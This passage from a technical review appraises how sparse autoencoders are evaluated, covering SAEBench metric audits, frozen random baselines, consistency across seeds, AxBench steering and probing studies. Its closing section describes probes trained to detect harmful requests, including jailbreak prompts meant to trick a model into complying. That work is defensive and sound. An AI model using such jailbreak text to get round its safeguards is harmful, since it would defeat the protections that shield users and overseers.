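One likely reason is that the perfect SAE has a single latent for each feature, and the unwanted cue in these tasks is either one feature or a combination of two. Removing ten latents therefore removes at least eight that don't represent the cue, and removing 500 removes at least 498, some of which the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the cue over many latents would suffer less. If this is right, SCR with many latents removed penalises an SAE for representing a concept with few latents, which the measure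 should reward. Real cues such as gender probably involve more features than the synthetic ones, so the −0.64 may overstate the problem for language models. But nobody knows how many latents a real cue should take up, so it is unclear how many to remove to get a trustworthy score.

Chanin's other evidence against the standard setting is weaker. On three variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, which he considers too wide a range for sampling noise to explain. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, however, and random rankings of five items have correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5. Sparse probing got 0.00 on one of the same variants, and there Chanin blames an irregular relationship between MCC and L0 in that group of SAEs, not the metric. TPP did much better on the variants than on the standard data, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.77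 compared with 0.18. (These TPP figures include the perfect SAE and some deliberately broken ones, which are easier to rank.)

SCR is also sensitive to the batch size used to train the probes, a setting unrelated to SAEs. When Chanin raised it from 16 to 64, SCR's correlation with MCC fell from 0.79 to 0.54.

So the case against TPP is strong, at least at the settings Chanin examined most closely. The case against SCR is strong when 50 or more latents are removed, but only moderate when 10 or 20 are.

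Sae-probes did best in the audit, but unlike SCR and TPP, it doesn't detect a scrambled decoder. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, the five-latent sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, and the automated interpretability score didn't change either. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Sparse probing uses only the encoder, so it can't show whether editing a latent will have the intended effect on the model. It presumably tracks MCC because SAEs that train well tend to have both a good encoder and a good decoder.

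### Telling similar SAEs apart

For each metric, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs from the training test by the fluctuation from checkpoint to checkpoint. A ratio of 1 means that the SAEs differ from each other no more than each one fluctuates. The ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for the original sparse probing, 2.6 for RAVEL's overall score and 1.8 for automated interpretability. SCR with up to 20 latents removed had a ratio of 3.5 to 3.9, so it separates SAEs better than two of the measures that Chanin recommends, although a metric can separate SAEs consistently and still put them in the wrong order.

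Those four SAEs were deliberately very different. Researchers more often compare small variations on one design, so Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each, on 300 million tokens. The variants differed only in whether training sampled one, two, three or four nested widths at random at each step.

For each of 34 SAEBench scores, he divided the variation into differences between variants, differences between seeds for the same variant, and fluctuations between checkpoints. In simulations with pure noise, the share of variation due to variants exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials, so he took a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence of a difference between variants.

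Seven of the 34 scores passed. Three measure reconstruction, and one is the proportion of latents that ever activate. The others are RAVEL's overall score and sae-probes with one and five latents. Sae-probes with two latents fell short, at 0.15, so even the best metric passes only narrowly. For the original sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%. If each variant were trained only once, differences in this score would mostly reflect the seed.

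Among the scores that did separate the variants, the best variant depended on the score. The variant with one sampled width had the best reconstruction in all three seeds, while the one with two did best on sae-probes with five latents. Across the metrics with a usable signal, the average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was +0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only +0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Even the one-latent and ten-latent versions of the original sparse probing test had a correlation of −0.4 on those variants.

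A more charitable explanation for these results is that the four variants are equally good. In that case, even a perfect metric wouldn't separate them, and imperfect metrics would rank them more or less at random. The variants' reconstruction scores do differ, but reconstruction isn't the same as quality. Testing similar variants on synthetic data, where their true quality is known, could distinguish the two explanations. Either way, researchers can't use most SAEBench scores to choose between variants this close.

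### What the audit leaves open

The training test used one layer of one language model. Chanin trained each of the four very different SAEs from a single seed and each Matryoshka variant from three, the minimum for separating the sources of variation. The Matryoshka SAEs may also have needed more than 300 million training tokens. A larger audit would need a lot of compute, since scoring all the checkpoints in this one took roughly 500 to 650 hours on an H100.

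The synthetic test left out automated interpretability and RAVEL, which needs a real model to edit. Chanin still recommends both, along with reconstruction and the two kinds of sparse probing. Automated interpretability and RAVEL scores have little noise and improve with training, but he points out that an arbitrary function of the latents could be just as repeatable and separate SAEs just as well. Nobody has shown that better SAEs score higher on these two metrics. Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, says he can't be certain that any of the metrics is correct for language models.

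The audit weakens SAEBench's best-known result, that Matryoshka SAEs lead on five of the eight measures, because two of the five, SCR and TPP, failed the audit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that Matryoshka SAEs still lead on absorption, which Chanin didn't audit, and on a disentanglement score that passed. That score must be RAVEL, because SCR and TPP failed and Chanin didn't audit unlearning. The remaining measure is sparse probing. SAEBench focused on its one-latent version, which is among the noisier scores in the suite.

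### SCR and TPP since the audit

SAEBench's maintainers don't appear to have announced any change to SCR or TPP in response to the audit. The software's documentation, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, listed both without a warning in early May 2026, just before the audit. It already included sae-probes alongside the original sparse probing. Chanin repeated his advice against SCR and TPP in the abstract for ICML 2026.

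Other researchers have kept using SCR and TPP. In August, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still said that a higher TPP score means a better SAE. In October, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported both measures with 20 latents removed. In one comparison, a fivefold increase in the data budget raised the loss recovered score from 0.945 to 0.961 but lowered SCR from 0.229 to 0.200. That drop might be the decline with training that Chanin described, or it might be noise, since it is slightly smaller than the threshold of 0.031. In November, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai et al., 2026) relied mainly on sparse probing to study models trained on their own output, but used SCR and TPP as supporting evidence about the causal role of latents.

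The best example of the alternative is *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), by Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, including Chanin. They tested a new design on Gemma-2-2B with sae-probes and RAVEL, but not SCR or TPP. With 524,000 latents, it scored 0.789 on one-latent sae-probes, compared with 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE. They trained the new design from three seeds and the Matryoshka SAE from five, and the standard deviation across seeds was 0.002 for each, so the gap of 0.015 is solid evidence of a difference on these tasks. On the original one-latent test, with one run of each design, the same gap would have been less than half the minimum reliable difference.

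The choice of version can also change how much a new design appears to improve on existing ones. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that its SAEs beat the available baselines on the original sparse probing test at both layers and both sparsity levels tried, but were only slightly better than the baselines on the 113 datasets of sae-probes.

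## Checking scores against random baselines

Chanin's audit tested whether SAEBench scores can distinguish one trained SAE from another. It should be easier to distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. Korznikov and colleagues fixed some of their SAEs' weights at random values, trained the rest, and report that these SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones.

### Frozen encoders and decoders

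They used three baselines:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. Only the encoder learns.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder's weights random. Training can change each latent's threshold and its direction in the decoder, but not the pattern it responds to.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets both halves learn, but each latent's direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

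Korznikov and colleagues trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, at L0 values from 80 to 320. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The paper's headline figures are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. In the same order, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on one-latent sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing (RAVEL's overall score).

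Those three figures don't all belong to the same baseline. The interpretability and editing figures come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and the probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder. The full results, averaged over three training seeds, look less like a tie:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
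| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the ordinary SAE on every measure. The one that ties it on editing scores 0.06 lower on probing, and the one that comes closest on probing scores 0.17 lower on editing. The Frozen Decoder in this table also used some information about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, it explained only 43% of the variance and scored 0.669 on probing.

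Their significance tests support the same conclusion. They made 30 comparisons per metric, covering both designs they tested, all three layers and every version of the baselines. The ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal. "Close to ordinary SAEs" would describe the probing results more fairly than "match".

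On the other two layers, ordinary SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on editing, and the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, so none of these SAEs could do the task, and their similar scores are not evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

### How much a "near-random" SAE can learn

The Soft-Frozen Decoder produced the most striking results, but it is much less random than it sounds. If a latent's direction has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction $d_0$, it has the form

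$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is a direction at right angles to $d_0$. Training can choose $u$ freely, and in Gemma-2-2B it has 2,303 dimensions to choose from.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the SAE can't align its latents with real features except by luck. The calculation rules out a similarity of 0.8 or more between a latent's start and a feature, and therefore a perfect match, but it doesn't rule out a partial one. A random direction typically has a similarity of 0.02 with any given feature, and a latent that starts there can turn until the similarity is about 0.6. The closest of 73,728 random directions starts at about 0.1 and can reach 0.68, so training can still bring latents much closer to real features.

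Tighter limits give an idea of what this room is worth. These results are for the same layer and L0, with uniformly random starting directions:

| Minimum similarity to start | Largest free component | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
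| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Giving the decoder directions a free component of just 0.31 closes about three-quarters of the gap in editing between the Frozen Decoder and the ordinary SAE. Editing scores drop when the directions can't move at all, which suggests that small learned changes matter a great deal for editing. Korznikov and colleagues instead take the stable scores under tight limits as a sign that the metrics are insensitive to learning.

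The encoder also learns freely in every row of that table. Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when latents activate, which the encoder decides, so freezing the decoder is a poor test of either. The Frozen Encoder is a better test, and it scores poorly on both. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5 and the ordinary SAE averaged 0.90. Its 73,728 random latents gave a probing score of 0.638, no better than the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from single coordinates of the 2,304-dimensional activation vector. The large number of latents therefore gave no advantage here, although Korznikov and colleagues suggest that it can inflate probing scores because some latents will match a concept by chance.

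The experiment shows that an SAE can get within a few hundredths of the usual scores under severe restrictions, though not that current metrics give random SAEs full marks. Papers on new designs often report differences of only a few hundredths. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a design train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each metric. This would quadruple the GPU time for training, at about 12 hours on an A100 (a data-centre GPU) for each SAE, but a lab could reuse the baselines as long as it kept the same model, layer and training data.

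### Putting a score between a floor and a ceiling

A raw score of 0.72 on RAVEL sounds like most of the way to perfect. To find out how much of the achievable range an SAE covers, one can compute

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling here is the 0.87 that Karvonen and colleagues got with a supervised method. They trained it for ten passes over the data instead of two, and their setup may differ slightly from that of Korznikov and colleagues, so the results below are approximate. The ordinary SAE's 0.720 then becomes:

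| Floor | Floor's score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| An edit that changes nothing | 0.500 | 0.59 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.554 | 0.53 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.641 | 0.34 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.728 | −0.06 |

The same SAE covers more than half the range between the floor and the supervised method, or none of it, depending on which baseline is the floor. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the wrong floor because it has learned too much, so an SAE would get no credit for anything a restricted SAE can also learn. The Frozen Encoder seems the most reasonable of the four because it is the strongest baseline in which one half of the autoencoder is completely random. With it as the floor, the SAE scores about a third of the way to the supervised method.

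Rescaling changes how large a difference between SAEs looks but not their order on a single metric, because it subtracts and divides by the same numbers for each. A gain of 0.02 on RAVEL is 9% of the range between the Frozen Encoder and the ceiling. Noise grows by the same factor. Editing scores for the ordinary SAE had a standard deviation of 0.049 across training seeds, so even with three seeds per SAE, the rescaled 0.34 has a standard error of about 0.13. An organiser who published rescaled scores would need to measure the floor from many seeds, because an error in the floor shifts every entrant's score.

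### SAEs trained on random language models

The other way to set a baseline is to train an ordinary SAE on a language model with random weights. Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions used the weights from before training, and others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also included a control in which a token got a new random vector each time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 latents from each SAE, and fuzzing tests measured how accurate the descriptions were.

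In the largest model, SAEs for the trained and random versions scored almost the same, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

The control suggests that random networks score well because they still turn the same word into a similar vector each time. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "Paris", and "responds to the word Paris" is an easy description to check. To test this explanation, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low. A random model's latents can thus earn a high interpretability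 score because they are easy to describe, even though they don't reflect anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs may find more in trained models, but argue that average interpretability scores can't establish this.

Karvonen and colleagues responded by running their own comparison, using TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs did much better than the random model's on sparse probing and SCR, where the random model's SAEs did about as well as reading values from the activation vector, or worse. On automated interpretability, the trained model's SAEs were only slightly ahead, even though SAEBench uses detection and Heap and colleagues used fuzzing.

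The reply defends sparse probing better than it defends automated interpretability. Even for probing, some of the gap between the trained and random models doesn't come from the SAEs, because a probe on the full activation vector is 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that they designed most of the measures to compare SAEs on the same model. For the interpretability score, the comparison with a random model implies a higher floor than the 0.71 that a judge could get by always answering "none". A score is little evidence of learned features unless it clearly exceeds the score of an SAE on a random model.

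### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction implies that an SAE has found the right features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. These features were independent of each other, unlike those in SynthSAEBench. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature, and a target L0 of 20.

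In one version, all features were equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In the other version, which is closer to real language, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained around 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

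The 7–9% figure can understate how much of the data an SAE captures. With frequencies spread this way, an SAE that finds only the most common 8% of features captures about 55% of all feature occurrences, and one that finds the most common 43% captures about 99%. Such an SAE may still be of little use to someone looking for deception, which might well be rare.

Rarity can't explain the failures in the first version, though, because all its features were equally common. The three designs that failed also had the right number of latents and the right L0, and TopK's success shows that recovery was possible. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. The unusual crowding of features may also have contributed. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature and its nearest neighbour have a cosine similarity of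 about 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where frozen versions of it did about as well, relative to the ordinary SAE, as frozen versions of the other designs.

### Whether two training runs find the same latents

If an SAE can do well with latents that stay close to their random starting directions, those starting directions may determine which latents it ends up with. Korznikov and colleagues found some direct evidence of this. After 5% of its training, one of their JumpReLU SAEs explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its latents had barely changed direction by that early point.

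Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% were. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

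Shared latents had higher detection scores on average, but some of the unshared ones are interpretable too. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. A single SAE therefore misses many interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

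Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) conclude instead, in *Position*, that researchers should measure consistency and choose designs that have more of it. Their score, which needs no labels, descriptions or judge, is the mean correlation coefficient between the latents of two SAEs. SynthSAEBench uses the same coefficient to compare latents with true features. On language-model activations, TopK SAEs scored about 0.80, and latents with similar directions tended to have similar descriptions. In a synthetic test with known features, agreement between SAEs tracked how well their latents matched those features.

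An average similarity of 0.80 can mean that 60% of latents matched perfectly while the other 40%, with a similarity of 0.5, had no close counterpart. The average also needs a random baseline, because the matching step finds the best available partners even for unrelated latents. The synthetic test used 16 features in eight dimensions, where two unrelated sets of random directions would score roughly 0.6. The standard SAE's agreement with the true features was 0.63, barely better than chance, while TopK's was 0.97. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the baseline is far lower, and unrelated latents almost never pass a 0.7 threshold by chance.

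Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and gated SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, the reverse of Song and colleagues' synthetic result. Training longer increased the overlap between seeds, and adding latents reduced it, so a comparison of designs would have to hold both fixed.

Consistency is also possible without quality. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, gives the same answer every time, but Karvonen and colleagues found its directions much less interpretable than SAE latents. Feature absorption could also be consistent, since the training loss rewards it whatever the seed. SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that this was true of every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's published collection. They think this probably explains why other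 researchers could match latents between neighbouring layers. High consistency therefore can't replace the other measures, though low consistency is a good reason to distrust an individual latent.

### Stability across sizes

The most optimistic evidence comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from the assumption that every activation is a sparse sum of directions from one fixed list, and prove that SAEs of increasing size should then recover more and more of the list, beginning with the most common features. For an SAE with $m$ latents and close to the lowest possible loss, the proof covers every feature whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

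$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the features are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. In words, a feature must be common enough compared with all the features that the SAE has no room for. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, it covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, which is about 360 for 131,072 latents. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than that.

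To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while the directions found by principal component analysis never overlapped by more than 15%.

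Peng and colleagues also found that features lost in a larger SAE can return in an even larger one. In the SAE with 512 latents, a latent for texts starting with "a" fired on 96% of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the matching latent fired on only 24%, because a separate "ab" latent had taken over. With 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent fired on 95% again, alongside a separate one for "ab". The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents, so they suspect that much feature splitting comes from too low an L0.

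These results are more consistent with Paulo and Belrose's than they first appear. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, or 2% of those in the largest SAE. Common features could be stable across sizes and seeds while most of the other 98% depend on the seed. This would also explain why larger SAEs have less overlap between seeds, and it matches the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, where SAEs found mainly the common features.

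Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested their predictions on the residual stream, where most SAE research takes place. The existing evidence there is discouraging, since SAEBench found that absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs kept getting worse as they widened to a million latents. On Peng and colleagues' theory, those SAEs were too sparse for their size, and general latents should return at a higher L0. Training wide SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at several L0 values, with several seeds for each, would test this prediction and the stability of the rarer latents.

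## Judging SAEs by whether they help with a practical task

An SAE could find the same latents in every training run and still be useless. Many researchers therefore ask whether an SAE beats other methods at a practical task, and set aside whether its latents match the model's real features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for this approach in a March 2025 post. They wanted a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests, and a fair comparison with well-built alternatives. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with something as hard as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something possible that was difficult before.

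### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with 13 other methods on two tasks. In concept detection, a method is used to detect whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, the method is used to make the model include the concept in its answers. The comparison used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are automatically written descriptions of latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs, so in principle the SAEs have a latent for each concept.

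GPT-4o mini wrote answers that include each concept, and the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as negative examples. This gave 144 labelled training examples per concept for less than a cent. The detection test used about 72 more, some deliberately hard because they contain a related word in a different sense.

The simplest supervised method, difference-in-means, finds a direction by subtracting the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones. It detects the concept by measuring how far an activation points along this direction, and steers by adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations. The SAE method uses the latent whose description supplied the concept, with the encoder for detection and the latent's decoder direction for steering.

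A language model judges each steered answer on whether it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads fluently ($f$), with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. In Jørgensen and Hansen's own run of the test, reported in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, giving an overall score of 1.5.

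Too strong a push ruins the answer and too weak a push has no effect. Wu and colleagues therefore tried 14 strengths for each concept on ten instructions, using half of the instructions to choose the strength and the other half for the score. These are some of the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | – | 0.615 |
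| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |

AUROC is the probability that a method scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction for both tasks. The bag of words method counts the words in a text and uses nothing from inside the model.

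Most of the SAE's deficit on detection came from using the wrong latent. When Wu and colleagues picked the latent using the 144 training examples instead of the descriptions, about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means disappeared. They accept that the SAE's poor results partly reflect the quality of automatic descriptions. A wrong description lowers only the SAE's score, because every supervised method learns from examples written to fit the description, whatever the latent responds to. But even the latents picked from examples barely beat the bag of words. If counting words is nearly enough, the detection task is a weak test of how well any method reads a model's internal activity.

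Choosing the latent this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe, which was nearly the best detector, steered worse than the SAE. A direction that is good for recognising a concept can evidently be bad for producing it, so one practical task isn't enough to judge how useful a method is in general.

*AxBench* has the subtitle "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". This is clearly true of prompting, which beat sparse autoencoders on 94.5% of concepts. Difference-in-means had a much smaller lead, and neither it nor sparse autoencoders steered well. Difference-in-means won on 59% of concepts, with ties counted as half, and in the later layer of each model it scored only about 0.02 higher on a scale that goes up to 2.

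### What changes when someone picks the latents

Jørgensen and Hansen describe their reply as a "partial rebuttal". They kept the AxBench scoring but replaced the automatic descriptions with labels that people had written, the tags on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. Using SAEs with 131,000 latents on two layers of Gemma-2-9B, they did the following for each forum:

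1. Measure the share of each post's tokens on which a latent is active, and predict a tag whenever that share exceeds a threshold.
2. Score every pair of latent and tag with a version of F1 that doesn't depend on how common the tag is.
3. Drop tags with too few posts (the cut-off was 50), and drop latents that appear to have little effect on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs, and test whether each latent steers the model towards its tag.

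On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, where LoRA scored roughly 0.6 on this model and the SAEs scored between 0.14 and 0.19. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their original descriptions, they got results close to AxBench's, so the improvement comes from the selection and the labels. They chose the settings using one layer and seven of the forums, and the method also worked on the held-out layer. It failed on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs.

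Some of the gain came from choosing better latents as well as describing them better, since the selected latents steered better than random ones even under their old descriptions. Filtering latents by their effect on the output made only a modest difference. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, because it means that latents chosen for when they activate usually also had the matching effect.

They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for every latent, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the two studies don't differ on this point.

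The experiment doesn't support the claim in the reply's title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, not from the Stack Exchange tags. Jørgensen and Hansen did rerun prompting on the tags, where it also improved and still beat the SAEs. The tags are presumably easier concepts, so LoRA might have improved on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run difference-in-means on the tags, though it is the obvious competitor because anyone with tagged posts could compute it in minutes.

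The selection also changes what is being measured. AxBench starts from a concept and measures how well a method can produce it, while the reply starts from all the latents in the SAE and keeps the 50 per forum that best match a tag. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept can't be sure that any of those latents represents it, whereas difference-in-means works for any concept with examples.

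The reply refutes the general claim that SAE latents are bad at steering. It also shows that the steering score depends as much on how the latents are picked as on the SAE, since a different procedure for picking them raised the score three- to fourfold. A benchmark that ranked SAE designs by steering would have to use the same procedure for all of them, and the ranking might change with the procedure chosen.

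The judge is another source of error. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that the judge scored 0 for the concept although the steering had plainly worked. In one, steered with a latent labeled "training" (in the sense of exercise), the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy". Such errors lower every method's score, but probably most where a latent's label is close to its real meaning but not exact.

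### Probing under difficult conditions

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests SAEs on probing, where they seemed to have an advantage. A probe trained on raw activations can fit any pattern in thousands of numbers. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should need less data and be less likely to learn a misleading pattern.

They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, on questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They chose the latents for their SAE probes the same way SAEBench's sparse probing does, but used 16 or 128 of them. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained on raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. Most of the results are for Gemma-2-9B.

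Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already has several other methods. For each dataset, they chose the method that scored best on validation data and then measured its score on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the test scores. Choosing the method on validation data prevents a common error, in which researchers try many SAEs and report the one with the best test score, which makes SAEs look better partly by luck.

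With plenty of clean data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly, because a method can win on validation data and then do worse on the test. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- **Noisy labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
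- **Shifted data:** test examples that differ systematically from the training examples, on eight of the datasets.

SAE probes gave no improvement on average under any of these conditions. Logistic regression did better than an SAE probe when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two directly on noisy labels and shifted data, where validation scores are misleading.

In one of the shifted datasets, the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. One latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, and its automatic description was about mentions of living rooms. On French sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description was correct for English text but didn't indicate this limit.

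The apparent advantage of SAE probes shrank when they were compared with stronger baselines. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, and their SAE probes had beaten the baselines on just 2.2% of datasets. Using the highest activation raised that to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results" until they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

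SAEs had one clear success. A latent that responds to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from a quarter of the labels. The latent was far more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate than logistic regression where the labels were right.

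These datasets can still be useful for comparing SAEs with each other, even though SAEs lost to logistic regression on them. SAEBench's sae-probes measure uses the same 113 datasets, and its one-latent version was among the least noisy scores in Chanin's audit. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs from the previous two years and found that the newer ones did slightly better, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. They also acknowledge that probing is a proxy. Even a perfect SAE could fail this test if, as they say is possible, a list of a model's true features would give a probe only a mild advantage.

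### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Smith and colleagues ran a similar experiment on one task with obvious practical value, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to trick the model into complying), then tested the probes on new datasets with different jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts were hard cases, such as a request to put a harmful-sounding text into capital letters.

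An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted data. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on ordinary test data but by 0.048 on the shifted data. So the reconstructions omit some information about harmful intent, and testing only on ordinary data would have revealed almost none of this loss.

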